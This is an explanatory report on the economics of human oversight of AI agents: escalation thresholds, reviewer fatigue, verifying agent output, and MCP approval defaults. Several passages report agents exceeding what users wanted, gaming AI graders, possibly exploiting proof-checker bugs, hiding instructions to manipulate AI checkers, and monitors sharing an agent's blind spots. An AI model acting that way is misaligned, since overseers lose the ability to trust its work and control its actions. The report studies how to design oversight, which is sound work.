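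An agent can ask for help at any step of a long task, but an early doubt may go away without help. Shaikh (2026) derives a rule for this situation in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*. The helper in the paper is a stronger AI model, but the arithmetic is the same for a person.

Suppose first that the agent can only hand over now or finish alone. If *n* steps remain and each costs *k*, the threshold becomes

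1 − *r* − *c*/*L* + *nk*/*L*

The last term accounts for the cost of the remaining steps, which handing over saves. At the final step this term is zero, so the rule reduces to the original one.

This version ignores a third option, which is to take one more step and then decide. In Shaikh's simulation of 40-step tasks, the agent alone would have succeeded on 60%. Under the simple rule, it handed over 68% of tasks, most of them after the first step, and 93.4% of tasks ended correctly. Under a rule that accounted for the value of waiting, it handed over only 40%, 96.0% ended correctly, and the cost was lower. Before the last step, this rule handed over a task only if the estimated chance of success fell below a threshold between 2% and 8%. At the last step, the threshold rose to 75%.

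Waiting is so attractive in this model because an error does no damage until the agent delivers its final answer. An agent that pays a supplier at step 12, however, can do damage at that step. It can reasonably carry on while it reads invoices and compares them with orders, but at the step before the payment it should apply the full threshold, as if that step were the last. If the payment can be recalled, waiting regains some of its value.

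Shaikh also finds that accurate self-assessment matters more than a cleverer rule. At the simple threshold, bad estimates add a cost of at most *L* times the average gap between the estimated and true chances of success. When 30% of the failing tasks produced the same signals as successful ones, accuracy in the simulation fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The agent also asked for help on 37% of tasks instead of 47%, so a drop in escalations can mean that an agent has become worse at noticing its failures. A first trial with two coding models confirmed two of the paper's three predictions, but it used a constant threshold, so it didn't test the step-by-step schedule.

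### A test in content moderation

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) applied cost-based escalation to AI models that label online content as hateful, violent or otherwise against the rules. They trained a small statistical model to predict whether each label was right, and sent labels that looked doubtful to a person. The predictions were based on the AI's probabilities for the possible answers, its reported confidence, and whether it had marked the evidence or the policy as inconclusive.

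The researchers set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error. By the formula above, review by a perfect reviewer is worth its cost only when the AI has less than a 36% chance of being right. This is hard for the predictor to satisfy, because it must find a group of labels that are mostly wrong when most labels are correct.

For GPT-4o mini on a set of English texts, the paper reports a cost of $127 for trusting every label, $132 for using the best simple confidence score to choose which labels to send to people, and $38 for using the trained predictor to choose them. The $38 figure cannot be right, because even a perfect predictor, which would send people only the wrong labels, would have cost about $81 (64% of $127). The paper's cost formula counts the saving from each caught error twice, first by leaving the error out of the cost of missed errors and then by subtracting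 its cost.

The results can be roughly reconstructed from the published accuracy scores. The test set had about 900 labels, 150 of them wrong. The predictor escalated 148 labels, of which about 105 were wrong, while the simple score escalated 331, of which about 117 were wrong. Counting each saving once, the total cost was around $120 with the predictor and $210 with the simple score. The predictor saved a little compared with no review, while the simple score wasted about $80 by sending people too many correct labels. On a harder set of videos in 12 languages, the predictor improved on simple scores for some AI models but not for others.

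In Bachar and colleagues' comparison, two methods caught similar numbers of errors, but one needed fewer than half as many reviews. This shows how much depends on choosing the right cases to review. It supports selective escalation less strongly than the paper claims, partly because the comparison assumed fixed costs and reviewers who catch every error that reaches them.

### Unknown losses, shared blind spots and queues

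The formula uses the average loss, which is hard to estimate when a few losses are enormous. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 payment errors cost $400 each and one costs $5 million. The average is about $5,400, far above the $625 at which review starts to pay. But a company with records of 300 past errors has a 74% chance of never having seen a $5 million one. In that case, it would set *L* at $400 and let the agent act alone. A company would also underestimate *L* if it left out losses to outsiders.

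Lonkar proposes that organisations set a maximum error rate for critical details, such as amounts and account numbers, instead of putting a price on those errors. The software may act alone only if the upper end of the estimated range for its error rate is below that maximum. A low average error rate on other details can't make up for exceeding it. Meeting this standard requires a long error-free record, which counts in full only if the cases are independent. Invoices that share one supplier's template aren't independent, because software that misreads one will probably misread the rest.

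Ghanem's warning about checkers that share an agent's mistakes applies to people too, since a forged email that fools the agent may well fool the clerk. A person and an automated check can also miss the same dangerous commands. In the experiment where paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused just six of the 116 commands that the check let through. They would have refused about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the check's.

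If those results held in the payments example, adding human review after an automated check would be very expensive. At a 1% error rate, 105,300 payments would contain 1,053 errors, and the human reviewer would stop six that the check had missed. At $5 a review, this would pay for itself only if each error cost at least about $88,000. The results may not hold for payments, since they come from coding commands, and the automated check may do worse on the agent's own mistakes than on planted commands. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic found that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted.

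Human review delays requests, and the delay grows as the company escalates more of them. Suppose a clerk can clear 20 requests an hour. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives an average time from request to answer of 1/(20 − *a*) hours, where *a* is the number arriving per hour. The average is six minutes at 10 requests an hour, half an hour at 18, and a full hour at 19, so escalating one more request an hour can double the average wait for the others.

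If the clerk can't handle every review that would pay for itself, the company has to choose among them. Lonkar models this limit by capping the share of cases sent to people at what they can handle. Under such a cap, the clerk should review the cases where a minute of review prevents the largest expected loss.

### A simulation of tired reviewers

A clerk may also become less careful long before running out of hours, which would make *r* rise with the number of requests. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deploying software to a test environment. The set was deliberately difficult, with 54 ambiguous actions and 23 that were disguised or adversarial. Turan labelled 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block.

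Those labels are one person's judgment. To see how open to dispute they were, Turan had a language model label the actions as three different reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, a counterpart to Cohen's kappa for three or more raters. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. If people disagree this much, a company has to decide whose view of acceptable risk to adopt before it can measure how often its agent is right.

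In the fatigue simulation, fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and every action above a cutoff went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer was fully reliable for a set number of requests, after which its reliability fell by two percentage points with each request, to a minimum of 20%.

| Requests before fatigue sets in | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
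|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating one more action gives the reviewer a chance to stop it, but makes the reviewer less reliable on every later action. Once more than a certain share of actions is escalated, the loss of reliability outweighs the benefit of reviewing another action. Many dangerous actions get through even at the best setting because the risk scores poorly separated safe from dangerous actions in this set.

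Turan acknowledges assuming the fatigue curve rather than measuring it. Escalating everything would be safest if the reviewer never tired, and the optimum would also change if the reviewer tired faster or took breaks. The 64% and 72% figures therefore don't show how much a real company should escalate. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports a similar simulation in which each prompt made the next approval more likely. The best approval policy depended on the fatigue settings, and the paper concludes that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter.

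### How carefully do people review agents?

The closest thing to a measured fatigue curve is the decline in refusals that Anthropic saw among its testers, who started out less reliable than Turan's reviewer is when exhausted. If a clerk caught only 13.6% of the payment agent's errors, matching the testers' overall rate, *r* would be about 0.0086 instead of 0.002, and the break-even loss would rise from $625 to about $3,700. At the testers' late-session rate of 5%, the break-even loss would be $10,000.

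A quick click costs much less than $5. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much spending longer on a review helps. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw 12 requests in one of four formats, three of which are compared here.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
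|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The action's details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24% | 14% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two formats could be due to chance, but both did much better than the short description. For a reviewer who costs $60 an hour, switching from the first format to the last adds about 28 cents per request. If 1% of requests are wrong, the switch prevents about three more errors in every 1,000 requests, so it is worth the expense once an error costs more than roughly $90. Reviewers also refused more legitimate requests, and if each of those refusals costs $5 to sort out, that threshold roughly doubles.

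Improving the prompt seems to give more benefit for the effort than adding more prompts. The benefit is probably smaller in practice than in the experiment, where half of the requests were unsafe. People who see one unsafe request in a hundred are likely to be less alert.

Uninformative prompts also lead people to stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and the prompt gave the user too little information in 31. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Only three of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reported reading such prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make them go away. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't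 ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This gap doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully, because a plan contains more to disagree with. But a reviewer who changes a plan can prevent a series of unwanted actions, which makes the review more valuable for the effort it takes.

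### Experts and repeat reviewers

Findings from the wider research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, are mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested annotations. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

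But *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. The four that found no automation bias all used experts working in their own field, and the studies that found only weak evidence of it also used experts on realistic tasks. A clerk who will have to explain a missing payment may therefore review more carefully than Anthropic's testers did.

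Software developers who review AI-written code are closer to that clerk. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code in their latest tenth of reviews than in their earliest. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

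Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains this best, but they didn't measure code quality, and the agents were updated during the study. If the code improved, it would be sensible to approve more of it with fewer comments. The change is also modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), which reports that figure from the same collection of pull requests, suggests the change may be too small to show up in the wording of comments. Reviewers still approve only 37% of changes, far below the 97% approval rate for permission prompts.

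It is unclear why people approve agents' actions, which matters to companies that grant agents more autonomy based on those approvals. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. That could reflect well-founded trust, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may instead come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. In that case, a company that reduced review because people kept approving would be relying on approvals that don't show the agent is safe.

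One way to reduce the number of requests without relying on past approvals is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes can't reach anything important. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure showing that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. A sandbox lowers *L* for most actions, so they no longer need review. But it protects the company only if it is configured correctly, and it can't contain a payment, which has to reach someone outside the company to be useful.

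### Checking the reviewers

IMDA warns about low override rates, where people rarely reject or change what the agent proposes, and about short response times. It also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

It is hard to judge a reviewer by their override rate without knowing the agent's error rate. If an agent is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer would override only 1% of its actions, and a reviewer who approved only 97% would be overriding some correct ones. If an independent audit finds that 1% of the agent's proposed payments are wrong, and the clerk reviewing them overrides 0.2%, the clerk is catching at most a fifth of the errors.

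Response times are also easy to misread. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the quickest format produced the most unsafe approvals, but the quicker of the two detailed formats produced fewer than the slower one. Yu and colleagues found that the median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, while comments became fewer and shorter. The pull requests probably spent much of that time in a queue. A company should therefore record how long a request is open on the reviewer's screen and compare that with the time similar requests usually need.

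The company can test the clerk more directly by planting errors in requests that can't take effect, as Anthropic did. If the clerk catches 40 out of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 66% and 90%. For the agent that is right 99% of the time, the break-even loss is then between about $560 and $760. The company could let the agent make payments alone where an error would cost less than that, and repeat the test whenever the clerk's workload changes.

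## When is an agent's work cheap enough to check?

A company that doubts its agent's work can review it, trust it anyway, or have a person do the task instead. Delegating the task and checking the result is worthwhile only if the checking, the repairs and the errors that slip through cost less in total than having a person do it.

### The cost of a checked task

Suppose the accounts-payable clerk needs 60 minutes to reconcile a supplier's statement with the company's records. The agent gets this right 80% of the time. The clerk takes 10 minutes to check its work and misses a quarter of the errors. When the clerk finds an error, they redo the whole task. Each missed error takes 600 minutes to sort out later.

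| Cost of delegating | Calculation | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every result | | 10 |
| Redoing the task after a caught error | 0.2 × 0.75 × 60 | 9 |
| Sorting out missed errors | 0.2 × 0.25 × 600 | 30 |
| Total | | 49 |

Delegation saves 11 minutes per statement. If a missed error took up 1,000 minutes, the total for delegation would rise to 69 minutes, and the clerk should do the work. The two options take equal time when a missed error takes up 820 minutes.

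In general, let *W* be the cost of doing the task by hand, *v* the cost of a check, *p* the agent's success rate, *m* the share of errors the check misses and *L* the cost of a missed error. Delegating with a check is cheaper than doing the task when

*v* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*)*W* + (1 − *p*)*mL* < *W*

Delegating without a check has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*. In the example, that is the best choice if an error would lose less than about 127 minutes. Between 127 and 820 minutes, the clerk should delegate and check, and above 820, do the task themselves.

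When missed errors are serious, a thorough check is worth more than a quick one. If each missed error loses 1,000 minutes, halving the checking time to 5 minutes only reduces the total to 64 minutes, so delegation still doesn't save time. If the clerk spends 20 minutes checking and misses only a tenth of the errors, the total falls to about 51 minutes and delegation saves time again.

The inequality assumes that the clerk never makes mistakes. If the clerk gets 2% of statements wrong and each error loses 1,000 minutes, doing the task by hand takes 80 minutes on average, counting errors, while delegating it with the original 10-minute check takes 72. A company that compares its agent with a flawless employee will therefore delegate too little. Time spent on instructions also counts, and a company that forgets it will delegate too much. Tomašev and colleagues include negotiation and writing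 specifications in the overhead, and conclude that short, predictable, low-stakes tasks may not justify a formal delegation procedure.

### When the worker decides how much to check

A company can tell its clerk to check everything, but the clerk decides how hard to look, and bears the effort of looking without bearing most of the loss from an error. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model what a rational worker would do. The worker chooses *d*, the probability of handing a task to the AI, and *s*, the effort spent checking the result. The probability that the task ends up right is

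(1 − *d*)*p*<sub>w</sub> + *d p*<sub>a</sub> + *d*(1 − *p*<sub>a</sub>)*φ*(*s*)*p*<sub>w</sub>

Here *p*<sub>w</sub> and *p*<sub>a</sub> are the success rates of the worker and the AI, and *φ*(*s*) is the share of AI errors that the worker detects with effort *s*. The three terms cover tasks the worker does correctly, tasks the AI does correctly, and AI errors that the worker detects and repairs. The worker detects more errors with more effort, but each additional unit of effort adds fewer detected errors and is more burdensome than the last.

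For any given level of checking, the worker's net benefit is a straight line in *d*, so the worker does best by delegating everything or nothing. A tiny change in the worker's skill or the AI's can switch the best choice from one to the other.

In the paper's illustrative settings, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. A worker who cannot spot the AI's errors at all loses 1.4 units on average by delegating, because the success rate falls by ten percentage points. This worker therefore does the task by hand as long as that takes less than 1.4 units of effort. Just above that point, the worker delegates everything, so the success rate drops at once from 75% to 65% and the value of the work to the employer falls from about 7.1 units to 4.9.

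A better AI can make the outcome worse. If the task takes this worker 1 unit of effort by hand, with a 75% chance of success, the worker won't delegate it to an AI that succeeds 65% of the time. Once the AI reaches 70%, the expected loss from extra failures is only 0.7 units, which is less than the effort saved. The worker then delegates the task, and the success rate falls from 75% to 70%.

Workers who are better at checking can also switch suddenly from doing everything by hand to delegating everything and checking it with considerable effort. This can still hurt the employer if the checks are good enough for the worker's purposes but not for the company's. In the model, the move from blind to checked delegation is smoother because the worker's checking effort grows from zero. Real checks often require a fixed amount of work, such as finding the original documents, which would make that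 move abrupt too. However, Huang and colleagues find that workers delegate only part of their work if delegation becomes more burdensome the more they do it, which makes the switches less abrupt.

An employer can reward checks that it can observe. In the model, this leads more workers to check, but an employer that rewards time spent on them may get slow checks instead of good ones.

Huang and colleagues also fit the model to one clinician who diagnosed 38 cases both alone and with an AI system's output. A diagnosis counted as right only if it matched the experts' on all 14 conditions. The clinician was right in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI, while the AI alone was right in 36.8%. Using the AI cut the average time per case by about a third. The researchers infer from these figures that checking took 62% as long as making the diagnosis, yet caught only 9.3% of the AI's errors.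 On those estimates, delegation would be worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong diagnosis were less than about six times the effort of reading the case, which is hard to believe in medicine.

The checking time is more trustworthy than the share of errors caught. Of 38 cases, the AI was right in 14 and the clinician working with the AI was right in 15, so the 9.3% depends on a single case. Huang and colleagues present the example to show how to use their model, not to test it.

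### Splitting a task until each part can be checked

A task that is too expensive to check as a whole may have parts that are cheap enough to check. Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", in which the delegator hands over a task only when there is a precise way to verify the outcome. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each part matches an available check, such as a formal proof or an automated software test.

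"Prepare this month's supplier payments" is a poor task by this standard. The company could split it into recomputing each invoice total, matching each invoice to an order, and comparing each account number with the one on file. Software can check all three in moments. Comparing documents can't settle whether the delivered goods were good enough to pay for. Tomašev and colleagues allow the delegator to assign such parts to people, so the warehouse manager would decide.

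Part of a task can be verified by inspecting the result directly, hiring a trusted auditor, using a cryptographic proof, or having several agents judge the result and rewarding those in the majority. A cryptographic proof can show that a particular program ran correctly on a particular input without revealing the data. It would not show that the input was genuine, so the program could run correctly on a forged invoice.

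The paper proposes a design but doesn't test it. One difficulty is the accumulation of small risks. If a company splits a task into ten parts and each has an independent 1% chance of an undetected error, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one part is wrong. Even if every part is right, the parts can fail to fit together, for example if the agent correctly matches every invoice from the wrong month. The company therefore needs to check the combined result, which may be the expensive check it was trying to avoid.

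### Proofs and copies

Some work needs no splitting because a computer can check all of it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets software verify every step. Reading one line per second without a break would take a person more than six months. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one checking program accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80.

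The day after the release, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they had to establish:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
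- The theorem it proves is exactly that statement, which two independent tools confirmed.
- The proof is valid, according to several checking programs.

Only the first of these needed human judgment about mathematics, and the statement is a few lines long. The check takes little effort because people can ignore nearly all of the agent's work. But they can complete it without understanding the proof, so mathematicians still have to explain its new ideas.

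The quick running times also leave out years of work on Lean, Mathlib and the checkers, which can themselves have bugs. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being asked, but he still wrote con-leche, one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof. It comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

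Software that copies an existing program is also easy to check. Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, describes spending three months using AI agents to reconstruct the source code of a shooting game. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* and reports that 83% of the functions match the original byte for byte. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes the recent wave of such projects partly to the agents' ability to compare their work with the original program.

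A byte-for-byte match proves only that a function reproduces the original, including any bugs. A function that doesn't match may still behave identically, so developers have to test the other 17% in some other way.

### Code that passes its tests

Most software has no original to match, so developers write automated tests, which cover only what somebody thought to test. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured what such tests miss. An open-source project's maintainers decide which changes it accepts. METR asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who or what had written each one.

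Maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. That figure allows for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they approved only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. Some of the rejected AI changes only had poor style, while others broke other code or failed to fix the problem. A company that relied on the tests alone would therefore let through many flaws, though the style problems would be far less harmful than broken features.

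The agents had one attempt each and, unlike a human developer, couldn't respond to feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models would probably do better. But they still fall short on some ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

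METR had also found that open-source developers worked more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025, when the best models could solve 40–52% of the problems in the same set of tests. METR thinks the gap between passing tests and satisfying a maintainer makes the slowdown slightly less surprising. Developers can lose time even when a model scores well if they have to find and repair faults that the tests miss.

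Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that developers often write a test to validate one specific change, so the test may reject a different but equally good solution. METR found this happening in only one of the 27 problems it examined. In the clerk's case, a check that wrongly rejected a tenth of the agent's correct work would add almost five minutes to the average time spent on each statement, because the clerk would redo work that was already right.

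### Work that experts can't agree on

Research proposals are much harder to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The paper estimates that another researcher would agree with them on 77%.

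Before the researchers discussed the proposals, their estimated agreement was 53%, barely better than chance. After discussion, it rose to 68% when counting only judgments in which they felt strongly confident, and reached the 77% only when Baig and colleagues also limited the count to pairs with clearly different scores. Some initial disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread a proposal.

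The benchmark is small, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points for each model, so it can't rank the models reliably. Still, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, though they were then among the leading models on general tests of agents, so being good at other work doesn't seem to be enough for this task. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers in *TASTE* seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the model had used very little computation. Both might do better with more time, but each check would then cost more.

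The main difficulty is that the benchmark's correct answers are opinions, and more time would not change that. Nobody carried out the proposed projects to see which would succeed. Doing so would be a much better check, but it would take far more work than writing or judging the proposals.

The subject matter alone doesn't explain why judging proposals is hard. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems with measurable results and let them design experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computation as the best human expert to reach the same score. Designing experiments and judging proposals are different skills, so the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable. But a company can check a measured result against a target, whereas it has to take a model's opinion of a proposal largely on trust.

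frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that people can delegate research with an easily verified numerical result even to an AI they don't trust, but must still decide which numbers are worth improving. An agent can also learn to satisfy the check without doing what the user wants. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from the user's intent. Passing a sound proof checker means having a proof. A high grade for a report may only mean that the agent knows what the grader likes.

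### Can another model do the checking?

A second model can greatly reduce the resources needed for checking. Suppose it checks each reconciled statement for the equivalent of one minute of the clerk's time and misses a quarter of the errors, as the clerk does. If each missed error counts as 600 minutes, the average total for delegating a statement falls from the equivalent of 49 minutes to 40. But if the model shares some of the agent's weaknesses and misses half of its errors, the average rises to 67 minutes, and the clerk would do better to reconcile the statement by hand.

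Ghanem's proposed ratio would reveal such a problem by comparing how often a checker misses the agent's errors with how often it misses errors from other sources. Evidence from real agents is scarce. The closest experiment concerns "activation oracles", models trained to describe what another model's internal signals contain. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) reports that Fornasiere and colleagues built oracles from two models with planted fixations, one on Italian food and the other on military submarines. Each oracle often missed the fixation it had inherited but caught the other one. The same pattern appeared in 20 models that the researchers had trained to keep a secret word.

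That is good evidence that a checker can miss a flaw it shares. It is weaker evidence about ordinary work, because the researchers planted the flaws and the oracles examined a model's internal signals instead of its invoices or code. Two copies of a model might catch each other's random errors, such as a misread digit, but both miss the same kind of forged document every time.

Shared flaws would also undermine the majority vote that Tomašev and colleagues suggest. If five agents use the same underlying model, they may all give the same wrong answer and collect the reward. Tomašev and colleagues warn that relying on a few models makes failures more likely to coincide. They also warn that a malicious agent could hide instructions in its work to manipulate an AI checker. A vote among similar models may not prevent this manipulation.

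The Riemann proof had better protection. Different people wrote several of the checkers, in different programming languages, in the hope that a bug in one would be absent from the others. The checkers also ran on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere with them. For payments, a simple program that compares account numbers with the supplier register would be a useful second check. Because it doesn't use a language model, it wouldn't share a model's errors and can't follow instructions hidden in an invoice.

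### Checks that come too late

All the savings from checking depend on someone still being able to act on the result. Suppose the agent pays the supplier as soon as it has reconciled the statement, and the clerk checks afterwards. If the clerk can recall a wrong payment with 20 minutes of extra work, delegation takes 52 minutes on average, only three more than if the clerk had checked first. If nobody can recall the payment, catching the error saves nothing, and the average rises to 130 minutes, with 120 for the errors and 10 for the check. The clerk would still learn how often the agent fails, which could help with later payments.

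Tomašev and colleagues recognise that errors may surface long after a task is marked complete. They suggest that whoever takes on a task should first put down a deposit, which they could lose if the delegator successfully disputes the result within a set period. Errors discovered after that would still damage the agent's reputation. A large enough deposit can compensate for a lost payment, but it can't make a leaked document secret again. The check therefore has to finish while someone can still undo the action, or before the action if nobody can.

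## How are an agent's tool calls sorted, and does a person approve the dangerous ones?

To check an action before it happens, software has to stop the tool call and ask a person, which it can do at two points. Most pairings of a popular open-source application with a destructive tool don't stop to ask at either point.

### From the model to the tool

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard. The user works in a host, an application such as a chat program or coding assistant, which runs the model. The host connects to servers, and each server offers tools. In accounts payable, the company's bank might run a server with one tool for reading balances and another for making payments. A payment then takes four steps:

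1. The host requests a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and required inputs, and may add hints about how the tool behaves.
2. The model picks the payment tool and fills in the account number and amount.
3. The host forwards the call to the server.
4. The server makes the payment and returns the result, which the host passes to the model.

The host can ask the user for approval before it forwards the call. The server can also ask before it acts, through elicitation, in which it returns a question for the host to show the user. In the version of the protocol released in July, the host then repeats the original call with the answer attached (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Earlier versions needed the connection to stay open, which some servers couldn't easily provide. The database company Supabase plans to use the new method to have users confirm queries that would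 delete data.

A server can use elicitation to ask the user only if the host supports it. Otherwise, the server has to go ahead or refuse without an answer, and the protocol doesn't specify which. The server also can't detect whether the host has already asked the user. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the official specification, a person should always be able to deny a call, and applications should show confirmation prompts. These are recommendations, so a host without any prompts still complies with the protocol.

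### Hints about what a tool does

A server can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool.

| Hint | What "yes" means | Value if the server omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No |
| Destructive | The tool may delete or overwrite things as well as add them | Yes |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside systems, such as the web | Yes |

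The tool for reading balances would be read-only. A simple payment tool wouldn't be idempotent, because calling it twice would pay the supplier twice. The host therefore shouldn't retry it automatically when a connection fails. The open-world hint also matters after the call, because content the tool returns from outside may contain an attacker's instructions. The default value of each hint is the worst case, so a host that followed the defaults would ask for approval before using any tool without hints.

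Nothing guarantees that a hint is accurate, so the operator of a malicious server can label a tool read-only and have it delete the user's files. The specification therefore requires hosts to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. While the hints were still a proposal, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a host could use a flag it couldn't trust. A host can't use one to make approval decisions. It should already assume that an untrusted server's tools are destructive, so a "destructive" label adds nothing and a "safe" label can't be relied on.

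Even honest hints have had little effect. In March, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported that many servers omitted hints and that most hosts trusted any server the user had chosen to install. It recommends network controls or a sandbox for anything that needs a guarantee.

### What coding agents allow by default

A developer who builds tools into an agent knows what those tools do and can set the approval rules directly. Tencent's *Permission Rules* describes the defaults for its coding agent, CodeBuddy Code. Anthropic documents several modes for Claude Code. In Manual mode the user approves most actions, while in auto mode an automated classifier decides instead.

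| Action | CodeBuddy | Claude Code, Manual mode | Claude Code, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file in the project folder | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Edit a file there | Asks | Asks | Runs, except for protected files |
| Run a shell command | Asks | Asks, unless it only reads | Classifier decides, unless it only reads |
| Make a network request | Asks if it goes through the shell | Usually asks | Classifier usually decides |

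Tencent doesn't state a separate default for CodeBuddy's built-in web-fetching tool. One of its sample configurations makes the agent ask before every fetch, and users can approve individual websites. CodeBuddy also asks before reading files outside the folders the user trusts.

CodeBuddy users can add rules that allow an action, deny it or always require approval, and a deny rule overrides the others. A downloaded project may come with its own "allow" rules, but they can't switch off CodeBuddy's safety check on high-risk shell commands until the user marks the project as trusted. If CodeBuddy can't show an approval prompt, it refuses any action that needs one.

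Anthropic has made auto mode the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Claude Code applies the user's own rules first, then allows reading and most edits in the project folder, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. By default, the classifier blocks many actions, including changes to live systems, mass deletion in cloud storage and leaks of sensitive data. A user can lift some blocks by giving specific permission in conversation. For example, telling the agent it can force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, has no effect unless the user also names the branch.

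OpenAI sorts tool calls more by where they act. By default, its agent can read and edit files in its workspace, but it asks before using the internet or going outside the workspace. Users can let an automatic reviewer handle those requests. The default settings avoid the prompts that CodeBuddy shows for each edit. Those prompts probably add little safety, because code edits are usually easy to inspect and reverse if the project keeps earlier versions.

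### One tool, many possible effects

A tool for reading files is easy to classify because it does only one thing. A shell tool runs whatever command the agent writes, so it can list the contents of a folder or delete them all. MCP's hints describe the whole tool rather than each call, so a server has to label a shell tool destructive for the label to be accurate. A host that relied on that label would ask for approval before every harmless listing. A payment tool has a similar problem because its label is the same for every amount and recipient.

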